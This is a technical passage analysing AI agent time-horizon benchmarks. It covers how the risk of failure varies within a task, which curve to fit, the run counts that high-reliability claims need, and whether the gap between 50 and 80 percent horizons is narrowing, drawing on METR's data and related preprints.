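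Here is how three kinds of agent would differ if all of them had the same ordinary curve, with h = 4 hours and β = 0.8:

| Hazard inside a task | Shift, in doublings | Task length for an even chance of two successes | Chance of two successes on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (κ_task = 0.8) | 1.25 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 33% |
| Constant (κ_task = 1) | 1 | 2 hours | 36% |
| Rising (κ_task = 2) | 0.5 | 2 hours 50 minutes | 43% |

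The differences in the last column are small, so it takes many tasks to tell the three apart. But the test doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. Zhao proves that if the average hazard up to time t in a task never increases as t grows, the shift must be at least one doubling.

The four-run horizons in Merlet Echavarría's preprint suggest that the hazard is not constant. If it were, the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four runs would be a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. On TH1.0 it was shorter by a factor of only 2.33, which in Zhao's model is a shift of about 0.61 doublings.

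### The results on METR's data

Zhao estimated the shift separately for each model, varying which tasks to include and how to weight them. Across more than 600 combinations of model and method, no 95 percent interval lay entirely above one doubling, so none gave evidence of a falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence against one.

For the leading models on TH1.0, meaning the five with 50 percent horizons of at least 100 minutes, the estimates point to a rising hazard. These figures use only pairs of runs that METR started at different times, so that a shared technical fault can't make them agree:

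| Model | Shift, in doublings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| o3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 |

The result is weaker on TH1.1. When all pairs of runs are included, nine of the ten leading models have intervals below one doubling. Only five of the ten have enough pairs from different times, and three of those five have intervals below one. None of the ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people, or only the tasks with estimated times.

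Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved. Across all the TH1.1 models Zhao could use, the median shift was 0.78 for tasks with measured times, 0.98 for tasks with estimated times and 0.66 for the two together. These medians don't all cover the same models, but the combined median is lower than both of the others, which suggests that pooling the two kinds of task may have produced some of the apparent rise. Zhao lists errors in human times and the mix of tasks as possible explanations but has confirmed neither.

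### What the test assumes

METR's data can't confirm the assumptions behind these estimates. One is that only the task itself makes runs agree. Any other source of agreement would reduce the shift, which would look like a rising hazard. But it would have to be strong to account for the whole rise. The hazard would be constant for the leading models if the leftover correlation between runs were 0.57 to 0.77 on TH1.0, or 0.26 to 0.65 on TH1.1.

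The test also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and that the mix of task types doesn't change with length in a way that distorts the curve. How often METR ran a task, and which runs it discarded because of technical errors, must be unrelated to the agent's performance. Simple random errors in METR's human times would make the estimated shift too large, so the evidence for a rising hazard would be stronger than it looks. Other kinds of error would leave the shift unchanged.

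METR's logistic curve must also have the right shape, and the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is evidence that it doesn't. Zhao tried a version that assumed no particular shape, but its intervals were so wide that they all included one doubling.

Even if all of this holds, using the shift to infer what happens inside a task requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task. Without it, a κ_task above 1 could mean that difficulty for an AI grows more than proportionally with human time. A two-hour task would then be more than twice as risky as a one-hour task from its first minute, even if the risk stays constant as the agent works.

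The size of the estimates is a reason to take this alternative seriously. Shifts of 0.24 to 0.43 correspond to values of κ_task between about 2.3 and 4.1. Taken literally, these values mean that 80 to 94 percent of an agent's total risk falls in the second half of every task, whatever its length. That share seems too high, because agents can also fail by misreading the instructions or choosing a bad approach, which can happen early.

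Fixed gaps in an agent's abilities could produce the same numbers. Suppose each hour of human work brings new requirements, each of which the agent either always or never meets. Longer tasks are more likely to contain a requirement the agent can't meet, so success falls exponentially with length, as in Ord's model. But every run of a given task has the same result, so the shift is zero and κ_task is infinite. The agent would fail at the same point in a task each time, without becoming more error-prone along the way.

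Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, and reports personally checking the proofs and results. The argument that the curve can't settle the question rests on standard results in survival analysis, so it is more secure than the evidence for a rising hazard, which is tentative.

### Cutting one task at several lengths

The experiment that Zhao proposes would use the same task at several lengths. Researchers could take an eight-hour task, define a checkable result after one, two and four hours, and run the agent many times on each version. If it passes the one-hour version 90 percent of the time, the three kinds of hazard predict very different results for the others:

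| Version of the task | Falling hazard (κ_task = 0.6) | Constant hazard | Rising hazard (κ_task = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 hours | 85% | 81% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 78% | 66% | 43% |
| 8 hours | 69% | 43% | 9% |

Because the task is the same throughout, differences between easy and hard tasks can't make the risk of failure appear to fall. Researchers could also insert a mistake partway through to see whether the agent corrects it or makes more.

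The closest experiments so far use artificial tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on four kinds of task at several lengths. A constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held steady and then collapsed. But the only alternatives considered were a straight line and a sudden collapse, so the study did not test whether the risk of failure falls during a task.

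In one task, the agent followed a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87 percent of the time with eight and 13 percent with 16. A constant hazard would have given about 75 percent with 16 links, so the hazard seems to have risen sharply. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 67 percent with eight links to 27 percent with 16, when a constant hazard would have given 45 percent. Results for weaker models were erratic, and one did better with 16 links than with four.

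Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But the average appears to include steps taken after a first error, and if so, the drop doesn't show that the hazard rose. Agents in the study rarely recovered from errors, so accuracy would have fallen even at a constant hazard as more runs went wrong.

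In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of task length from the effect of earlier mistakes. The models they tested looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total, one number per turn. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but accuracy fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes at turn 100. When they made every earlier answer correct, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, but the largest were nearly perfect.

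Only the test with a correct record measures the hazard in the strict sense, which is the risk of failure for an agent that has not yet failed. Errors that lead to more errors matter in tasks where a single mistake doesn't cause failure, because they make recovery less likely. In the same experiment, earlier mistakes didn't affect versions of the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. This weakens the case for compounding errors in agents such as o3 and GPT-5, which also reason before they answer. However, every step in the running-total task is equally difficult, so the experiment can't show whether failure is more likely at the start or the end of a real software project.

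## Can the horizon at 99 percent be known?

Current test suites can't measure the horizon at 99 percent. METR's formula can produce a figure, but it depends mostly on which type of curve the analyst fits. Curves that agree closely at 50 and 80 percent can give very different horizons at 99 percent, and METR has too few runs on very short tasks to choose between them.

### Two curves through the same points

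A hypothetical agent has a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 2 hours, so its horizon ratio is 5. A logistic curve passes through both points if β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. A Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task, passes through both if κ is about 0.70. The table also includes a constant hazard, which has no adjustable shape and so matches only the 50 percent point.

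| Success rate | Logistic | Weibull | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 47 minutes | 41 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 2.9 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 3 seconds | 52 seconds |

At 99 percent the logistic horizon is twice the Weibull one, and at 99.9 percent it is 3.6 times as long. The constant hazard puts the 99 percent horizon at 1/69 of the 50 percent one, which Ord rounded to 1/70 in his 2025 paper. (The paper also prints 1/70 for 99.9 percent, where the formula gives about 1/700.)

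The curves separate because they approach 100 percent success at different rates as tasks get shorter. When the task length t is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon h, the chance of failure is roughly (t/h)^β on the logistic curve and 0.69 × (t/h)^κ on the Weibull curve. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent success cuts failures to a tenth. For this agent, that requires tasks 14.5 times shorter on the logistic curve, 26 times shorter on the Weibull curve, and 10 times shorter with a constant hazard. The gap widens again with each further tenfold cut in failures.

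For tasks that take between two and ten hours, the logistic and Weibull curves are less than one percentage point apart. An evaluator would need about 20,000 independent runs on five-hour tasks to have an 80 percent chance of telling them apart at the usual 5 percent significance level. On 90-second tasks, where the curves predict failure rates of 0.56 and 1 percent, about 2,200 runs would be enough.

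### Ord's factor of 20

In his 2026 post, Ord reports a much larger gap, with the Weibull curve fitted to METR's data putting the 99 percent horizon at a twentieth of the logistic curve's figure. He adds that the data don't show which curve to prefer, and concludes that horizons at 99 percent are "deeply uncertain".

Two curves that share their 50 and 80 percent points can't differ by that much. The factor between their 99 percent horizons is the horizon ratio raised to the power 0.42, so it is 2 for a ratio of 5 and 2.6 for a ratio of 10. A factor of 20 would take a horizon ratio of more than 1,000.

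Curves fitted separately don't have to share those points, because the best fit across all the tasks depends on the type of curve. For the earlier agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours, the logistic curve with β = 1 and the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 differ by only six percentage points on one-hour tasks. But the 99 percent horizon is 2 minutes 25 seconds on the logistic curve and 12 seconds on the Weibull curve, a factor of 12. If β were 1.13, the factor would be 20.

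Ord's figure is therefore plausible for separate fits, but he doesn't state which agent or agents it describes. It can't serve as a general conversion from one curve to the other.

### Little evidence about short tasks

The invented agent's 99 percent horizon of one and a half to three minutes falls between METR's single-step tasks and most of its longer ones, where there are few tasks. METR acknowledged in its January note that the single-step tasks, which make up 66 of the 228 in TH1.1, are lower in quality than some easy public benchmarks. This matters a great deal for a threshold that allows one failure in a hundred, but it hardly affects the growth trend, for which it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

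Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AIs barely changes across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, which causes another problem. The logistic curve gives the invented agent a 93 percent success rate on 30-minute tasks and 99.3 percent on 2-minute tasks, so its whole climb from 93 to 99 percent falls within that range. If difficulty didn't change at all there, an agent at 93 percent on 30-minute tasks would also be at 93 percent on 2-minute tasks, and its 99 percent horizon would be below 2 minutes.

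Errors in the human times also matter more at this end of the curve. According to METR's March analysis, 80 percent of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true time. If the true times of tasks listed at 2.9 minutes vary that much from the listed figure, the invented agent would fail about 1.5 percent of them, compared with 1 percent if the times were exact. The failure rate rises because tasks that take longer than listed add more failures than the shorter ones remove.

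New tasks could fill the gap, but METR says on its tracker page that very short tasks are harder to design and to time people on reliably. Newsroom America describes much longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update. These help locate the 50 percent horizons of the newest agents, but they add no runs on tasks of a few minutes.

### A floor of random failure

All three curves approach 100 percent success as tasks get shorter, but an agent might have a small chance of failing at any task, however trivial, for example by misreading an instruction or putting its answer in the wrong file. That chance would limit the agent's success rate, and the agent would have no horizon at any success rate above the limit.

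In March, METR tried multiplying the logistic curve's predictions by 0.995, so that an agent's predicted chance of failing is always at least 1 in 200. METR based the figure loosely on research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. METR wrote that the exact choice "was not carefully considered".

Here is what such floors would do to the invented agent, starting from its logistic curve:

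| Success rate | No floor | Fails at least 1 in 200 | Fails at least 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 9 hours 53 minutes | 9 hours 46 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours | 1 hour 57 minutes | 1 hour 53 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 17 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 2.9 minutes | 1.3 minutes | none |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | none | none |

A failure rate floor of 1 in 100 shortens the 50 percent horizon by about 2 percent and removes the 99 percent horizon altogether, because the success curve approaches 99 percent but never reaches it. Nobody could detect such a floor from the middle of the curve. METR did observe that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. But when it predicted results on task families left out of the fit, a curve with a ceiling on success did about as well as one without.

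Flawed tasks can impose the same kind of ceiling. If they held scores to 98 percent, as METR's January note warns, every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero. Evaluators would have to check failures on easy tasks one by one to separate the agent's mistakes from the benchmark's errors. They would also need to check the successes, since a scoring program might pass bad work.

### How many runs a claim of 99 percent needs

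An evaluator could avoid the choice of curve by testing an agent many times on tasks of one length. If the agent's true success rate is 99 percent, it passes n independent runs in a row with probability 0.99^n. This drops below 5 percent at 299 runs, so 299 successes without a failure are enough to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is at least 99 percent. A single failure raises the number considerably:

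| Claim | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

An agent that only just meets the standard will nearly always fail this test. With a true success rate of 99 percent, it has a 5 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. An agent with a true rate of 99.9 percent has a 74 percent chance of passing.

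These numbers assume independent runs on a random sample of tasks, which repeating the same tasks doesn't provide. If an evaluator runs 50 tasks six times each and the agent always gets the same result on a given task, the 300 runs contain only 50 separate tests. A perfect record then supports only a claim that the success rate is at least 94 percent. METR's data lie between that extreme and full independence.

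Even a perfect score on all of METR's tasks, at all lengths combined, wouldn't establish a 99 percent success rate. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Passing every task would support an average success rate of at least 98.7 percent if all the tasks counted as independent, but only about 96 percent if each family counted as one test.

METR estimates that measuring 99 percent horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of human completion times. Diversity matters as much as the number of tasks, because a narrow set could leave out the kinds of tasks that the agent fails in real use.

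Someone who needs an agent for one recurring job can test it on 300 new examples of that job and count the failures, without fitting a curve. The result holds as long as later work resembles the examples and the agent doesn't change, but it doesn't show how reliable the agent is on other work of the same length.

### Forecasts at high reliability

In *Three hazards under one horizon*, an October 2026 preprint, Pranay Mahendrakar discusses three accounts of agent failure: a constant hazard, errors at individual steps, and METR's logistic curve. According to Zhao's summary, Mahendrakar argues that these accounts describe different levels of the same data. The trend at 50 percent hardly depends on which account is right, according to the preprint's subtitle, but every high-reliability forecast does. Mahendrakar recommends publishing how often an agent succeeds on each task over repeated attempts.

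The invented agent gives a sense of the amounts involved. Suppose horizons double every seven months and the success curve keeps its shape. The delay between the 50 percent horizon reaching some length and a stricter horizon reaching the same length would then be:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.6 years | 4.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 99.9% | 5.5 years | 6.7 years | 7.8 years |

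At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, these delays would be a little over half as long.

Under steady exponential growth, the choice between the logistic and Weibull curves affects the estimated 99 percent horizon much more than the date when agents are forecast to reach a given horizon. Halving the estimate delays that date by only one doubling, or seven months. Even Ord's factor of 20 shifts it by only about two and a half years.

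A floor of random failure would distort a forecast far more. If an agent fails one trivial task in 100, a longer 50 percent horizon doesn't bring a 99 percent horizon any closer unless that failure rate also falls. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, which assumes either that agents have no such floor or that it is falling fast enough not to matter. METR's time-horizon data are too sparse to test either assumption.

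## How much of the gap comes from the way the curve is fitted?

For Claude Opus 4.6, the way METR fits the curve seems to account for about half of the gap. Under the standard fit, the model's 50 percent horizon is ten times its 80 percent horizon, and several reasonable changes to the fit reduce the ratio to five or six. Most of the evidence comes from METR's March 2026 note, in which Alexander Barry refitted the same runs in about a dozen ways. He often used Opus 4.6 as his example because it had the longest 50 percent horizon at the time, so its results depend more on the analyst's assumptions than other models' results do.

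### How failures on easy tasks flatten the curve

METR picks the curve that makes the observed results most likely, so a result that is very unlikely under a curve counts heavily against it. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours should fail a one-minute task about once in 720 attempts if the slope β is 1, and about once in 53 if β is 0.6.

One such failure lowers the log-likelihood, the quantity METR maximises, by 6.6 on the steep curve and by 4.0 on the shallow one. The shallow curve fits longer tasks only slightly worse. Each pass on a three-hour task lowers the log-likelihood by 0.14 more on the shallow curve, so if all results have equal weight, it takes about 19 of those passes to outweigh the single failure. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore determine the slope of the whole curve.

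Barry tested this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered record is better than the real one, yet the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The ratio between them dropped from 10 to about 4.5, which means the curve's slope rose from 0.59 to about 0.92.

The horizons move in opposite directions because the curve tilts around a point between them. The original and altered curves cross at a task length of about five and a half hours, where both give a success rate of about 62 percent. The altered curve is steeper, so it gives a longer horizon at success rates above 62 percent and a shorter one at rates below that. The same change didn't substantially lower the 50 percent horizon for the other models Barry tested.

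This tests how sensitive the fit is. It would be too generous as a correction, because Opus 4.6 did fail some of those tasks, and they may not all have been easy. When Barry dropped the 66 single-step tasks, which take people a few seconds, horizons changed by less than 10 percent. That suggests the failures that affect the fit were mostly on tasks of a few minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch starts at about two minutes, so a task of that length can be harder for an AI than METR's formula assumes.

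### The regularization error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also flattened the curves by mistake. Instead of choosing the h and β that best fit the results, it maximised

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

The second term is regularization, a penalty that stops a model from fitting noise in its data. This penalty pulled every slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that human time has no effect on success. METR corrected the error by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

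The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and generally raised 80 percent horizons. The changes at 80 percent were larger for earlier models. The correction also tended to raise the weakest models' 50 percent horizons. These models fail most of the tasks in the suite, so their curves probably tilt around a point below 50 percent, and a steeper slope then lengthens both horizons.

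The horizon ratio depends only on β, so the penalty had inflated it for every model, including those in the original paper. The ratios of four to six that Kwa and colleagues reported were therefore somewhat too large. Opus 4.6's ratio of 10 was calculated after the correction.

### Other curves

Barry fitted eleven alternatives to METR's curve. Some allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, including one that caps success at 99.5 percent. Another replaces the logistic curve with a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100 percent much more slowly. If both curves have a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 2.4 hours, the logistic curve predicts failure on 0.3 percent of one-minute tasks and the Cauchy curve on 5.6 percent. An occasional failure on such a task therefore affects the Cauchy fit much less.

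Two of the alternatives minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates, which also limits the influence of surprising results. Four others assume no formula for the curve. The simplest of these averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

For recent models, these alternative curves lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. If one curve had produced both maximum changes for Opus 4.6, its horizon ratio would be about 3.3. The two changes may come from different curves, so the ratio on any of them is at least 3.3.

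When Barry tested the curves on task families left out of the fit, the logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, though most of the other logistic fits and the Weibull curve did about as well. With a shared slope, every model has the same ratio between its 50 and 80 percent horizons. For Opus 4.6, Barry's rounded figures imply a 50 percent horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of 5.2.

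When Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, the shared slope did better than separate slopes on all three measures for the 80 percent horizon. Separate slopes did better on only one of the three measures for the 50 percent horizon. There is therefore good reason to think the shared slope gives the better estimate of Opus 4.6's gap, and it roughly halves the ratio.

### Errors in the human times

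METR's fit treats every human time as exact. Barry estimated the errors by measuring how much times varied when several people completed the same task, and by comparing METR's estimates for some tasks with the times it later recorded for people doing them. He found that about 80 percent of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true time, and 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error. Under his model, 80 percent of averages of four successful attempts are within a factor of about 1.7. But METR had no usable human times for 29 percent of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

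Errors like these make the curve shallower. The invented agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours and β = 1 succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks. If half of the tasks METR lists at one hour really take three hours and the other half take 20 minutes, the agent passes 57 percent of the first group and 92 percent of the second. The average is 75 percent, so its measured 80 percent horizon is too short. Errors of the same size on tasks listed at four hours cancel out, because the success rates of 25 and 75 percent average to 50 percent.

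Errors in the listed times of the longest tasks also inflate the 50 percent horizon. METR is more likely to have overestimated the times for these tasks than for others. If a model passes a task that is listed at 20 hours but really takes 8, its curve extends too far to the right.

Barry couldn't remove the errors, so he used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which involves adding more. At each of several levels of extra noise, he made 200 altered copies of the data and refitted the curve to each. He then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the estimated 50 percent horizon by 36 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by 9 percent, reducing the ratio between them from 10 to 6.

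The extrapolation is uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as he thought the data already contained, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150 percent. Overall, he judged that correcting the human times might lower the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, which would cut the ratio between the two by about 40 percent. But he couldn't rule out a decrease of anywhere from 0 to 60 percent in the 50 percent horizons or an increase of anywhere from 0 to 50 percent in the 80 percent horizons, so the ratio might not change at all or might fall by nearly three quarters.

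In his reply to Moss, Kwa also expected that accounting for errors in human times would steepen the curves and lengthen the 80 percent horizons. Removing real differences in difficulty as well would overcorrect, because the result would be the typical horizon and METR wants the marginal one.

As a simpler check, Barry reduced the listed length of every task over eight hours to exactly eight. Recent models' 50 percent horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent and their 80 percent horizons by less, so this change reduces the ratio between them only slightly. Some 50 percent horizons stayed above eight hours, so large overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths can't be the only reason for horizons that long.

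An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between the two horizons. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as typical professionals, both horizons would be twice as long as they should be. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would lengthen or shorten horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it averages the times, and including them raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent in the same analysis. Including them would also widen the gap if people fail more often on long tasks, because the long times would then increase by more than the short ones.

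### Leaving out the public tasks

AI companies could have trained models on METR's 34 public tasks. Dropping those tasks lowered Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by 40 percent, but Barry found that most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent. The 80 percent horizons generally changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse.

Opus 4.6's large drop comes almost entirely from the public machine learning research problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed at least one run on four of them. Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time and the other in 86 percent of runs. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores were probably genuine.

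Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon is about 51 minutes and its 50 percent horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, a ratio of about 8. Dropping the tasks lowers both horizons considerably but narrows the gap between them only a little.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian's bending line of difficulty against log human time is the same for every AI, and so is the slope. The simpler of their two models is

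log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where α is an AI's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. The second model adds separate task difficulties and correlated runs.

In the simpler model, the 50 and 80 percent horizons are always ln 4 / β apart in difficulty. In human time, they are much further apart if the nearly flat stretch of f lies between them.

A horizon inside the flat stretch is also hard to measure. Suppose an agent passes 82 percent of 2-minute tasks and 78 percent of 30-minute tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is somewhere between 2 and 30 minutes, but an error of two percentage points in its success rate could move the estimate to either end of that range, and the ends differ by a factor of 15. Even 100 independent tasks of the same length would leave a standard error of about four points. The 50 percent horizon has the same problem when it falls in the flat stretch.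 For the six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes on METR's fit, the new models changed the estimates substantially, and some moved outside METR's original 95 percent intervals.

Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, fitted METR's data with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. The horizon ratios depend heavily on whether the two horizons are on opposite sides of the flat stretch:

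| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49 seconds | 3.1 minutes | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 3 minutes | 46.5 minutes | 15.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 2.4 minutes | 45.4 minutes | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.7 minutes | 57.8 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7 hours | 6.2 hours | 3.6 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon is only about a quarter longer than that of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its 80 percent horizon is nine times as long. A modest gain in success on tasks of a few minutes is enough to move the 80 percent horizon across most of the flat stretch.

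The low ratios for recent models are less certain. Isotonic regression produces a stepped curve, and a handful of tasks can determine where it crosses 80 percent. In Gulyas's tests, it predicted unseen results better than METR's logistic curve, with an average squared error of 0.112 compared with 0.121. But when Barry left out whole task families, he didn't list his own isotonic fit among the curves that predicted about as well as METR's. Gulyas published the analysis on a personal web page, without peer review.

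Nguyen and Fithian also scored their horizons at the 80 percent level, averaging over thresholds from 75 to 85 percent so that the score didn't depend on one exact level. Both their models did better than the shared-slope logistic curve under all three ways of weighting the tasks. But for most individual AIs, the margin of error was too wide to show an improvement.

Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two models and the shared-slope logistic curve are nearly the same. The flat stretch therefore explains large and erratic ratios among older AIs, but accounting for it does little to narrow the gap for an AI like Opus 4.6, whose 80 percent horizon is already above 30 minutes.

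### How much of the ratio remains

Barry also combined the noise correction with several types of curve, with and without the public tasks. His figures give these horizon ratios for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected ratios are approximate, because most of them have to be worked back from rounded percentages:

| Type of curve | All tasks | All tasks, corrected for noise | Private tasks | Private tasks, corrected for noise |
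|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope | 10.3 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 8.8 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| Weibull | 9.9 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Sharing the slope narrows the gap most, followed by correcting for noise. Their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, because both mainly correct the same unusually shallow slope. The 99.5 percent ceiling and the removal of public tasks have smaller effects, and switching to a Weibull curve makes almost no difference. Reducing the ratio between the two horizons from 10 to 5 puts the 80 percent horizon about 2.4 halvings of task length below the 50 percent horizon, compared with 3.4 in the standard fit.

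Some of the remaining factor of five could also come from the fit. The shared slope is based on the same failures on easy tasks and the same uncertain human times as the separate slopes. Correcting for noise should make the shared slope steeper too, but the ratio stays at 5.2, perhaps because Barry kept the slope fixed when he added noise. His Bayesian model roughly doubled recent leading models' 80 percent horizons, but he wrote in reply to Moss that it often gave somewhat longer 50 percent horizons as well. In those cases it reduced the ratio by less than half.

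Barry thought the choice of tasks added more uncertainty than any of these decisions about the fit, often a factor of two in either direction. Adding tasks has already reduced the uncertainty in the 50 percent horizon. After TH1.1 added more long tasks, METR's upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

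## Is the gap between the two horizons narrowing?

The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon isn't shrinking. In 2025, METR's 50 percent horizons were mostly four to six times as long as its 80 percent horizons, and for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the ratio was about ten. It is hard to tell whether that rise is real, because the newest agents pass most of METR's long tasks. "The gap" can also mean the difference between the two horizons in hours, or the delay between the 50 percent horizon reaching a given length and the 80 percent horizon reaching it, and these three measures don't have to change together.

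Suppose the best agents start with horizons of one hour and 15 minutes, and both horizons double every seven months:

| Months later | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 4 | 45 minutes |
| 7 | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 4 | 1.5 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 4 | 3 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 4 | 6 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 4 | 12 hours |

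The ratio stays at 4, while the difference doubles every seven months along with the horizons. The delay stays at 14 months. The 80 percent horizon reaches one hour in month 14 and four hours in month 28, both 14 months after the 50 percent horizon. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, such as METR's, the two trends are parallel lines. Marcus similarly describes the 80 percent version of the chart as having "the same general shape" but much lower performance.

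The ratio falls only if the 80 percent horizon grows by a larger percentage than the 50 percent horizon. If the 80 percent horizon doubled every six months in this example, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2.5 by month 28, but the difference would still grow from 45 minutes to more than nine and a half hours.

### The trend up to 2025

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019 and the 80 percent horizon every 213 days. At those rates, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon would grow by only about 0.6 percent a year. If the ratio had doubled over the six years studied, with the 50 percent horizon still doubling every 212 days, the 80 percent horizon would have doubled about every 235 days.

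So the ratio had no strong trend up to early 2025, though a six-year average is slow to reveal a recent change.

Some projections treat the ratio as a constant. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which projects how far leading AI models will stay ahead of weaker ones, assumes a seven-month doubling time and a fixed ratio of five. With the ratio fixed, a model's chance of success on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours depends only on its 50 percent horizon. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would fail 11 percent of one-hour tasks if the ratio were five, and 18 percent if it were ten.

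### Published pairs

METR's published figures come from two task suites, and it calculated the TH1.0 figures below before correcting its fitting error in March 2026:

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.0 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 44 min |
| o3 | TH1.0 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 1 h 12 min |
| GPT-5 | TH1.0 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 1 h 52 min |
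| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 4 h 22 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 | about 10 h 50 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 | at least 12 h 54 min |

The difference in hours has grown by a factor of at least 17 from the first row to the last. The ratio also rises through most of the table.

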